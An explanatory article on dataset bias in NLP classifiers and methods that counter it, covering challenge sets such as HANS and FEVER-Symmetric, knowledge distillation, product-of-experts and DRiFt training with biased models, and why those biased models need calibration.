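# Using biased models and knowledge distillation to train classifiers that resist dataset bias

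## Dataset bias, biased models and knowledge distillation

Dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but does not hold in general. The usual examples come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. In SNLI, a large NLI dataset, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is labeled *contradiction*. A classifier should have to compare the two sentences to get this label right, but it can also get it from the word "not", because negation and contradiction tend to occur together in SNLI. This clue is unreliable elsewhere. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) introduces the problem with the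 example that a model relying on negation will decide that "I love dogs." contradicts "I don't love cats."

Researchers also call such a pattern a shortcut or a spurious correlation. One family of remedies starts by deliberately training a biased model, which learns to predict the label from the pattern alone. Its predictions identify the training examples whose labels can be predicted this way, and they change what a second model, the main model, learns from the same examples. Only the main model is deployed. Some versions add knowledge distillation, in which a model trains on another model's output probabilities instead of, or as well as, the original labels.

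### How crowd workers create the pattern

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and in its more varied successor MultiNLI (MNLI). Each worker received a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows that the shortcuts workers took left patterns in the hypotheses. Workers could quickly contradict a premise by negating it, or write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose or a cause, so words like "because" became signs of a neutral hypothesis. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog") or cut words out. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that occur in their premise, against 0.2% of the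 other hypotheses.

SNLI's instructions probably contributed to the dataset's bias. They explained the task with a premise about two dogs running through a field and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in the dataset.

To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of MNLI's two test sets. Always guessing the most common class would have scored about 35%. Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models beat the majority guess on six of ten NLI datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve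 Cross-dataset Generalization Ability* (2019).

He and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. They split an input $x$ into $g(x)$, the real evidence (in NLI, the meaning of the two sentences), and $b(x)$, the biased features, such as particular word choices. Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for probabilities in the data that the model will meet later. The real evidence keeps its relation to the label $y$, so $p(g(x) \mid y) = q(g(x) \mid y)$. The biased features stay as common as before, so $p(b(x)) = q(b(x))$. Dataset bias means that these features no longer predict the label in the same way:

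$$p(y \mid b(x)) \neq q(y \mid b(x))$$

On this definition, the problem is the relation between a word and the label, and the word itself is harmless. Deleting "not" from every hypothesis would be a poor fix because it would change what the sentences mean. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing every training example that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but saw two difficulties. Removing all contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, creating a new artifact that points the other way. The easy examples also contain real inferences that a model still has to learn, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". Better data collection would help, but He and colleagues doubt that it can solve the problem, since the people who write training data are almost never the people who later use the model. These difficulties are reasons to change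 the training instead of the data.

### The training sets and their challenge sets

An ordinary test set cannot expose dataset bias because it comes from the same source as the training data and has the same bias. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy, while accuracy on data where the bias no longer predicts the label is called out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers measure out-of-distribution accuracy with challenge sets, each designed so that a model relying on one particular bias will fail.

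MNLI, with 392,702 training pairs, has two challenge sets that recur throughout this literature. The simpler one is the hard split, the test examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. On the matched test set, which comes from the same genres as the training data, the best of the three full NLI models they tried scored 87.6% on the examples the classifier got right and 64.1% on the hard ones.

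The other is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test for bias from word overlap between the two sentences. In a typical item, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor." and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." Every content word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, yet the premise does not entail it, so a model that equates shared words with entailment will get this wrong. HANS also tests two narrower versions of this heuristic: that a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words (from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced"), and that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it (from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept"). For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where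 it misleads. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all.

They then trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was state of the art at the time. All four scored well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it was not, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on sentence pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

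McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can classify them correctly using another shortcut. BERT also does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require it to distinguish subjects from objects, so a lack of grammatical knowledge does not explain its score of zero. But architecture had some effect, since a model that received parse trees as input did better than two of the others on several of the misleading cases after training on the same data.

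The same problem appears in fact verification. FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and a model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without the evidence and got 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the majority guess. Annotators had often produced false claims by negating true ones, and 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. Because BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia could also have helped it identify false claims, Schuster and colleagues trained a different claim-only model twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% and 54.1% respectively, so world knowledge accounts for only a small part of the result.

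Their challenge set, FEVER-Symmetric, is built to remove the clue. For example, one original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that supports it. The researchers wrote a second claim, that he is an American actor, and altered the evidence to support that instead. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a model that ignores the evidence can only guess. The researchers built the full set of 956 pairs, too few for training, from 239 original pairs that the leading FEVER system of the day had classified correctly.

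For paraphrase identification, the training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has more than 400,000 pairs of questions labeled for whether they mean the same thing. In QQP, pairs that share many words usually have the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the challenge set, PAWS, using word swapping and back translation to produce pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Evaluations of QQP models typically use a small subset of PAWS with 677 question pairs, most of which are not paraphrases.

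Visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about an image, also has a bias, because some answers are so common for a type of question that a model can answer without using the image. VQA-CP v2 re-splits an existing dataset so that the common answers differ between training and test. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example of questions that begin "What sport", for which the most frequent answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

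The table shows how much performance BERT lost on the language challenge sets after ordinary training. The MNLI rows come from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), the FEVER row from Schuster and colleagues, and the QQP row from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019).

| Training set | Bias | Challenge set | BERT, ordinary test | BERT, challenge set |
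|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Telltale words in the hypothesis | MNLI hard split | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| MNLI | Shared words suggest entailment | HANS | 84.6% | 61.1% |
| FEVER | Telltale phrases in the claim | FEVER-Symmetric | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| QQP | Shared words suggest a paraphrase | PAWS | 91.3% | 32.2% |

Half of the examples in HANS are entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, and 61.1% is only eleven points better. A model that ignores the evidence in FEVER-Symmetric also scores 50%. On PAWS, a model that relies on the shortcut can score well below 50%, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer for most pairs. All of these challenge scores come from models of 2019 and 2020, which are much smaller than the language models of 2026, and they don't show how a current model would do.

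An easier way to pass these tests is to train on data that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from below 40% to 85% by adding PAWS examples to the training data. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that suitable extra examples would also solve HANS, but they deliberately don't use them. They want a method that needs only a general description of the bias, for cases where nobody has such examples.

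### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The debiasing methods all work on a classifier's probabilities. A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an NLI model computes logits of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

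Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, measures how far these probabilities are from a target distribution $p$. An ordinary label puts all of the target probability on one class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. In the example, that is 0.07 if the correct label is entailment and 4.07 if it is contradiction. Training lowers the average over all examples, which is the main reason shortcuts cause trouble. If a shortcut gives the right answer on nearly every example, the average is already low, and a few hundred exceptions with high cross-entropy barely raise it in a set of 392,702.

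### Distillation and temperature

The target in the cross-entropy formula can be another model's whole probability distribution instead of a single class, and distillation depends on this. Distillation began as a way to save computation. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and a colleague showed how to compress a large ensemble of models into one small network. They ran unlabelled data through the ensemble and trained the small network to reproduce its scores.

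*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) generalised the method and gave it the name "knowledge distillation", as *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) notes. A student model learns to match the probabilities, called soft targets in the paper, that a teacher model produces. Hinton and colleagues argue that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information, which the correct label alone does not contain. For example, a good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW very little chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

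A confident teacher makes the information hard to use. In recognising handwritten digits, a teacher might give one particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Numbers that small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

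At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ flattens the distribution. For the logits 4, 1 and 0 from above, $T = 4$ gives probabilities of 54.3%, 25.7% and 20.0%. The order of the classes is unchanged, but the student now has to match the smaller values as well. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

When correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second, usually much smaller, cross-entropy term for them at $T = 1$. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so they multiply the soft term by $T^2$ to keep the balance between soft targets and labels roughly the same when the temperature changes. At very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to minimising the squared difference between the teacher's logits and the student's. Hinton and colleagues describe the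 earlier compression work in the same way, which lets them present it as a special case of their method.

Hinton and colleagues' best-known demonstration used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made only 74 errors when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, but the distillation data included no shifted copies, so the small network gained some of the benefit of those images through the soft targets alone. In another test, Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of the distillation data. After they corrected one offset, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

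That is good evidence that soft targets pass on a teacher's way of generalising. It is also a reason for caution about dataset bias, because plain distillation does not separate what a teacher has learned correctly from its shortcuts. A BERT teacher with ordinary training on MNLI will be confident that sentences with overlapping words entail each other, and a student that copies it faithfully is likely to become just as confident.

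### Biased model, teacher and main model

A biased model and a teacher are easy to confuse because both finish training before the main model starts, then stay fixed and contribute output probabilities to its training. However, the main model should learn to resemble the teacher and avoid the biased model's strategy.

Researchers deliberately weaken the biased model by restricting it to input that is insufficient for the task, so any success must come largely from the bias. He and colleagues tried three such restrictions for NLI: the hypothesis alone, the words of both sentences without their order, and a set of hand-made features such as word overlap and the presence of negation. On MNLI these models scored 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4%, against 35.4% for always guessing the majority class. No restriction isolates the bias perfectly. As He and colleagues point out, a bag of words still carries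 some of a sentence's meaning, so part of the 66.1% comes from using that meaning rather than the bias. Clark and colleagues adapt the restriction to each dataset, and for VQA-CP their biased model receives only the question type. Papers also call the biased model a bias-only model, a naive model or a weak learner.

The teacher model receives the full input and does the task as well as it can. The main model is the student, and it also receives the full input. In Utama and colleagues' method, the teacher is a BERT model with the same architecture as the student, so distillation doesn't produce a smaller model. Researchers call this self-distillation.

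Utama and colleagues use a teacher, a biased model and a main model together. For a sentence pair with heavy word overlap, the teacher predicts entailment with high confidence. The biased model, which uses only overlap features, also predicts entailment, and this matches the label. The agreement suggests that the example is easy because of the overlap, so the method makes the teacher's probabilities less confident before the main model trains on them. Many debiasing methods have no teacher and use only a biased model and a main model that learns from the ordinary labels.

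### Two lines of descent

The methods without a teacher go back to a different idea of Hinton's. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several probability models by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result to sum to one. The product can be sharper than any single expert's distribution because each expert can rule out what the others allow. A mixture, the usual alternative at the time, is a weighted average of the models, so it can never be sharper than the sharpest of them. In Hinton's example, which models sentences, one expert ensures that the tenses agree, another checks grammatical number, and each can be vague about everything else.

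Hinton's experts were generative models, which assign probabilities to whole data vectors such as images, and he trained them jointly. The rescaling step then requires summing over every possible data vector, and most of his paper is about how to avoid this sum. Classifiers do not have this problem because they sum only over labels, of which there are three in NLI and a manageable number in most other tasks.

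In 2019 several groups independently applied Hinton's product of experts to dataset bias. Clark and colleagues combined a biased model with a main model in this way, kept the biased model fixed and trained only the main model. Since the biased model already accounts for the shortcut, the main model gains little by learning it again. At test time they discarded the biased model and used the main model alone, whereas Hinton had wanted the whole product.

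He et al. arrived at almost the same procedure from residual fitting, in which a second model learns what the first leaves unexplained. They add the two models' logits, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, and train the main model on the sum. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson applied a product of experts to FEVER, using a biased model that received only the claim. All of these methods require someone to identify the bias beforehand. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) set out to remove that requirement.

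Utama and colleagues introduced distillation to this area in 2020 to address a weakness in the product methods. Those methods reduce the influence of examples that the biased model can solve. Because such examples make up much of the training data, the main model's in-distribution accuracy tends to fall. Utama and colleagues wanted the main model to keep learning from every example but be less confident on the biased ones. Soft targets suited this aim because a target distribution can represent uncertainty about an example without removing it from training.

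## Multiplying the main model's predictions by a biased model's

Clark and colleagues explain how a product of experts can stop a visual question answering model from answering without using the image. In their example, the answer to one type of question is almost always "green". The biased model receives only the question and learns to give "green" a high probability. Multiplying the two models' probabilities then gives the right answer to most of these questions before the main model has learned anything about them, so learning to answer "green" would hardly lower the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from questions with other answers, which the main model needs the image to get right.

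The approach works with any architecture because it changes only the loss. Under one assumption about the data, a perfectly trained main model makes exactly the predictions supported by the evidence other than the shortcut.

### The two training stages

In the first stage, researchers train the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy on its restricted input, then freeze it. Let $b$ be its probabilities for one training example and $p$ the main model's. In the second stage, they combine the two:

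$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

This amounts to multiplying the probabilities class by class and dividing by the total:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. At test time, the main model's own $p$ is the prediction.

Any predictor can serve as the biased model. For a dataset of trivia questions, Clark and colleagues built one from the output of a program that marks the names of people, places and organizations. They warn that the biased model should not overfit, because it trains on the same examples as the main model. If it memorizes labels, it will make confident predictions even on examples that contain no shortcut.

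In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson train both models at once instead of in separate stages, and stop the biased model's own loss from changing any parts that the two models share. To handle several known biases, they train a biased model for each and multiply the main model's probabilities by those of all the biased models. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes multiplying the main and biased models' predictions as widely used in language research, and keeps this method but replaces the single biased model with several "bias experts".

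### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the product by splitting an input $x$ into its biased features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b})$$

They then assume that the two parts are conditionally independent given the label. In NLI, this means that among contradictions, for example, the presence of "not" in the hypothesis says nothing about the rest of the evidence. The last factor then simplifies to $p(x^b \mid c)$. A second use of Bayes' rule turns it into $p(c \mid x^b)\,p(x^b)/p(c)$, and $p(x^b)$ drops out because it is the same for every class:

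$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

Researchers want the factor $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, but they usually can't train a model of it directly because they can't remove the bias from the input. They can, however, train a biased model of $p(c \mid x^b)$ and train the product of its predictions and the main model's to match $p(c \mid x)$. If the biased model estimates its factor correctly, the main model has to estimate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$ for the product to match.

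Conditional independence is often too strong an assumption, and Clark and colleagues found that a main model can learn to cancel the biased model's output when the biased model fails. However, there is some evidence that ordinary networks combine features in roughly the product form. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined an image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. The logits for the bird alone and the background alone added up to approximately the logits for the whole image, so this classifier had come close to the product form without any debiasing. The result covers only one dataset, and separating the evidence in a sentence is harder than separating a bird from its background.

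### What happens to the class prior

The formula in the derivation divides by $p(c)$, the frequency of each class in the training data, but the training formula does not. Clark and colleagues justify this differently for each dataset. The three classes in MNLI are equally common, so the term has no effect. In their question answering experiments, the answer is a position in a passage, and the biased model cannot easily learn a class prior. In VQA, they want to remove the prior anyway.

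When some classes are more common than others, leaving out the term makes the main model learn $p(c \mid x^{-b})/p(c)$, the prediction that would be right if all classes were equally common. For example, if 90% of the training examples belong to class A and an input contains no useful evidence, the correct in-distribution probabilities are 90% and 10%. The biased model already supplies these, so the main model learns 50% and 50%.

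Omitting the class prior can be desirable. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and aims for high accuracy with every group weighted equally. During training, the method adds $\ln P(y, a) = \ln P(y \mid a) + \ln P(a)$ to the logits. The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. The result is the product of experts without the class prior, with the label frequencies for each attribute as the biased model. Omitting the prior is therefore correct if the goal is equal performance on every group, but not if the classes will be as imbalanced in use as they were in training.

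*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) keeps the class prior and uses a similar decomposition to exploit the shortcut rather than remove it. A shortcut can still help predict the label in a new setting, even if its correlation with the label has reversed. The method therefore relearns this correlation in the new setting, using the robust model's predictions as labels, and multiplies the result into the robust model's predictions. So the derivation doesn't require discarding the biased model, though that is the safe choice when nobody knows how the shortcut will behave.

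### Residual fitting and the gradient

DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), the method of He and colleagues, adds logits where the product of experts adds log-probabilities. The two differ only by a constant that is the same for every class, and softmax ignores such constants, so both methods have the same objective. He and colleagues write it, apart from a term that training cannot change, as the maximization of

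$$\log p_y - \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k$$

The first term is the ordinary objective. The sum in the second term is large when both models put their probability on the same class, so maximizing the expression discourages the main model from favoring the same class as the biased model unless that class is the correct label.

The gradient shows how strongly each example affects training. Let $m_k$ be the main model's logit for class $k$. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

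$$-m_y + \log \sum_j b_j e^{m_j}$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k} = \hat{p}_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same gradient with $p_k$ in place of $\hat{p}_k$. Training therefore pushes up the logit of the correct class with a strength of $1 - p_y$ in the ordinary case and $1 - \hat{p}_y$ with the product.

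For an NLI example whose hypothesis contains "not", suppose the biased model predicts $b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and the main model predicts $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for contradiction, neutral and entailment. The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum of 0.45 gives $\hat{p} \approx (0.89, 0.07, 0.04)$. If the correct label is contradiction, the gradient that raises the main model's contradiction logit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.11. If the correct label is entailment, the gradient that raises the entailment logit grows from 0.8 to 0.96, and the one that lowers the contradiction logit grows from 0.5 to 0.89. The main model therefore learns less from an example that fits the shortcut and more from one that contradicts it.

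If the biased model gives the correct class a probability of 1, then $\hat{p}_y = 1$, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the biased model's output is uniform, it cancels from the product, leaving $\hat{p} = p$ and the ordinary gradient. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* describes the zero-gradient case as one where the biased model classifies the example correctly, but the gradient is zero only if the biased model is also certain. When it gives the correct class a probability of 80%, the gradient still has a magnitude of 0.11.

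*Learning from others' mistakes* adds the case where the biased model is certain and wrong. With two classes, the main model has a single logit $m$ for the correct class and the biased model has $w$. The push is $1 - \sigma(m + w)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A main model with $m = 5$ is already over 99% sure of the right answer, so ordinary training would hardly change it. But if the biased model has $w = -5$, the push is still 0.5. Training on such examples continues until the main model is confident enough to outweigh the shortcut. The method therefore depends on the dataset containing some of these examples, and *Learning from others' mistakes* checked that MNLI does.

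The formula depends only on the final probabilities, so its effect is the same whether the main model got the right answer from the meaning of the sentences or from the shortcut. The training signal is weaker in both cases, which is one reason in-distribution accuracy tends to fall.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name "product of experts" for a different method, which weights each SNLI example by the inverse of a power of the biased model's confidence. Confidence is the probability of the biased model's top class, whether or not that class is correct. Examples on which the biased model is confidently wrong therefore get less weight, whereas multiplying the two models' predictions would emphasize them. Mathew reports that agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0% with almost no loss of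 accuracy. This is weak evidence even for Mathew's own method, because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, and its comparison of different weighting strengths is a simulation.

### DRiFt's test with planted clues

Nobody knows exactly how much bias a real dataset contains, so it is hard to tell whether a method has removed it. He and colleagues therefore began by adding an artificial bias to SNLI. They put the name of a label and the word "and" in front of each hypothesis. In training, the name was the correct label with a probability they called the cheating rate, and a random label otherwise. On the test set it was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly. For the biased model they chose HYPO, a BERT model that takes the whole hypothesis as input, to imitate a researcher who suspects that the hypothesis contains a bias but doesn't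 know what it is.

They trained three main models this way: BERT; ESIM, which reads the sentences with recurrent networks; and Decomposable Attention (DA), which compares individual words and ignores their order. With ordinary training, all three models lost little accuracy when the cheating rate was low. Above a rate of 0.6 their accuracy fell considerably, and at 0.9 it was about 20% below its level without planted clues. With DRiFt, the largest fall was about 5%. However, the DRiFt models started with lower accuracy, because HYPO had also learned useful information from the hypotheses and the main model could not fully recover it.

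He and colleagues estimated the best possible result by deleting every example in which the planted clue gave the label away and training on the rest. This method did better than ordinary training at every rate. They describe it as equivalent to DRiFt with an ideal biased model, one that is certain on the biased examples and uniform on the others. A model given only the planted word could not behave this way, because a label placed there deliberately looks the same as one that came up at random. A researcher therefore could not reach this result just by knowing what the clue is.

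Even the deletion method lost accuracy at high rates because few examples remained. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports a similar decline with 20,000 MNLI examples and a different biased model. At a rate of 1, every method fails. The planted label is then as reliable as the real evidence, so nothing in ordinary training favors the evidence, and DRiFt's biased model is perfect, which makes the gradient zero. He et al. conclude that such a dataset needs outside information, such as additional or altered examples.

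### DRiFt's results on challenge sets

For the biases that already exist in NLI data, He and colleagues compared HYPO with their other two biased models, CBOW (the bag of words) and HAND (the hand-made features). On SNLI, HYPO reached 61.8% accuracy, CBOW 81.2% and HAND 76.7%, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label. They also tested a simple alternative, deleting every training example that the biased model classified correctly.

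The table gives their results for BERT trained on MNLI. The HANS columns contain F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's examples that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The entailment score comes first, followed by the non-entailment score. A model that always answers "entailment" would get 66.7 and 0.

| Training | MNLI accuracy | HANS: shared words | HANS: unbroken run of words | HANS: grammatical unit |
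|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| DRiFt with HYPO | 84.3% | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| DRiFt with CBOW | 82.1% | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 |
| DRiFt with HAND | 81.7% | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Deletion with HYPO | 65.5% | 67.2 / 46.0 | 65.2 / 36.6 | 75.5 / 72.2 |
| Deletion with CBOW | 54.9% | 5.4 / 66.4 | 8.5 / 64.2 | 34.8 / 65.3 |
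| Deletion with HAND | 51.7% | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

The product is clearly a better use of a biased model than deletion. BERT with ordinary training almost always answers "entailment". DRiFt raises the non-entailment scores in every column and also improves the entailment scores. Models trained after deletion with CBOW or HAND answer "non-entailment" to almost everything, which mostly replaces one bad rule with its opposite. Deletion with HYPO does better and has the best non-entailment score in the last column, but it lowers accuracy on MNLI by 19 points.

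It is less clear from the results why the method works. HAND is the only one of the three biased models designed around word overlap, and on HANS it behaves exactly like a model that always answers "entailment". As the theory predicts, it produced the best debiased DA and ESIM models. DA's non-entailment score on shared words, for example, rose from 0.5 to 27.1 with HAND but only to 1.7 with HYPO. With BERT, however, HYPO gave the largest gain on shared words, from 7.8 to 79.8, although HYPO never sees the premise and so cannot learn word overlap. The derivation does not account for this gain. He and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes BERT more robust, beyond the effect of DRiFt. They trained BERT for eight epochs with DRiFt and four without it, so longer training may also have contributed.

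A biased model that captures useful features can also discourage the main model from learning them. This especially hurts DA, which uses little more than a bag of words. With CBOW as the biased model, DA's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, while BERT, which can learn much more from sentence structure, lost only 2.4 points.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on stress tests that Naik and colleagues built in 2018. These tests attach irrelevant phrases such as "false is not true" to ordinary examples to add a negation or reduce word overlap. BERT's F1 score for entailment on the negation test was 2.4 with ordinary training, and DRiFt raised it to between 4.3 and 17.9. On the overlap test, it rose from 19.2 to 27.5 with HYPO but fell to 15.0 with HAND, the model with overlap features. The added phrases also make the sentences unlike anything in the training data, as He and colleagues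 point out, so a poor score need not come from the bias.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reports that multiplying BERT's predictions by a claim-only model's raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%. Accuracy on the ordinary FEVER development set went from 86.0% to 86.5%.

### Why the biased model has to be calibrated

The gradient depends on how confident the biased model is, so the method needs its probabilities to be accurate as well as its answers. The target of training makes this requirement precise. Cross-entropy is lowest when the product matches the true probabilities $P(y \mid x)$ in the training data. A main model flexible enough to reach this point will therefore learn

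$$p_k \propto \frac{P(k \mid x)}{b_k}$$

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that an input contains a cue for one of them and no other evidence. The cue is right 70% of the time. If the biased model is calibrated, it gives the cued class a probability of 70%, and the main model learns probabilities proportional to $0.7/0.7$ and $0.3/0.3$, or 50% for each class. This is the desired result, since nothing except the cue favours either class. If the biased model is overconfident and gives the cued class 95%, the main model learns probabilities proportional to $0.7/0.95 \approx 0.74$ and $0.3/0.05 = 6$. It then gives the cued class about 11%, which means it treats the cue as evidence against that class. If the biased model is underconfident and gives the cued class 60%, the main model gives it 61% and still relies partly on the cue.

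Real evidence can be too weak to correct such an error. If the meaning of the sentences makes the cued class 85% likely, the main model in the 95% case will still assign that class a probability of only 41% and pick the wrong class.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give two theorems about this problem for two equally common classes, keeping the assumption of conditional independence. The first theorem considers all inputs for which the biased model assigns the same probability $l$ to class 0. The calibration error is the gap between $l$ and the actual share of class 0 among these inputs. Beyond a certain threshold, the larger this error is, the less often the main model predicts the class that the real evidence favours.

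The reason is easiest to see when the bias is equally strong in all of these inputs. Let $t$ be the true probability of class 0 given the bias alone, and $a$ its true probability given the whole input. The real evidence favours class 0 exactly when it raises the probability above what the bias gives, so that $a$ is greater than $t$. The main model divides by $l$, so it picks class 0 exactly when $a$ is greater than $l$. It is therefore wrong whenever $a$ lies between $t$ and $l$. Widening the gap between $t$ and $l$ can add inputs to this range but never remove any. In the last example, the cue and the evidence together make the cued class 93% likely, which lies between the true 70% and the reported 95%. The proof shows only that accuracy never improves as the gap widens. Accuracy falls only if some inputs lie in the added range.

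The threshold is necessary because the strength of the bias varies among inputs with the same $l$. Xiong and colleagues assume that it stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of some value $l_0$. The threshold also depends on $\alpha$, the lowest probability that the real evidence ever gives to the class it favours. It is below $2\epsilon$ as long as

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2l_0(1-l_0) + 2\epsilon^2}$$

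and increases with $\alpha$ after that. With $l_0 = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is below 0.10 if $\alpha$ is under about 0.62, but between 0.22 and 0.32 if $\alpha$ is 0.8. Decisive evidence can survive a badly calibrated biased model, while weak evidence cannot. The theorem therefore matters most for tasks like NLI, where people often disagree about the right label.

The second theorem is about in-distribution accuracy. The best possible in-distribution predictor always picks the most likely class given the whole input. The main model picks a different class exactly when the biased model gives the most likely class a higher probability than it really has. In the example of the cue with no other evidence, the most likely class has a true probability of 70%, so a biased model that gives it 95% makes the main model pick another class. Making an overconfident biased model less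 confident should therefore improve accuracy on the ordinary test set as well as the challenge set, while correcting an underconfident one should lower in-distribution accuracy.

### Calibrating the biased model in practice

Xiong and colleagues found that commonly used biased models were poorly calibrated on MNLI and FEVER. Their method, MoCaD, recalibrates the biased model's outputs after that model is trained and before the main model is trained. They tried two standard calibration methods. Temperature scaling uses a temperature, as distillation does, but chooses it to minimize cross-entropy. This changes the biased model's confidence but never its answers. Dirichlet calibration applies a fitted linear transformation to the log-probabilities, followed by softmax, which makes it more flexible and means it can change the answers.

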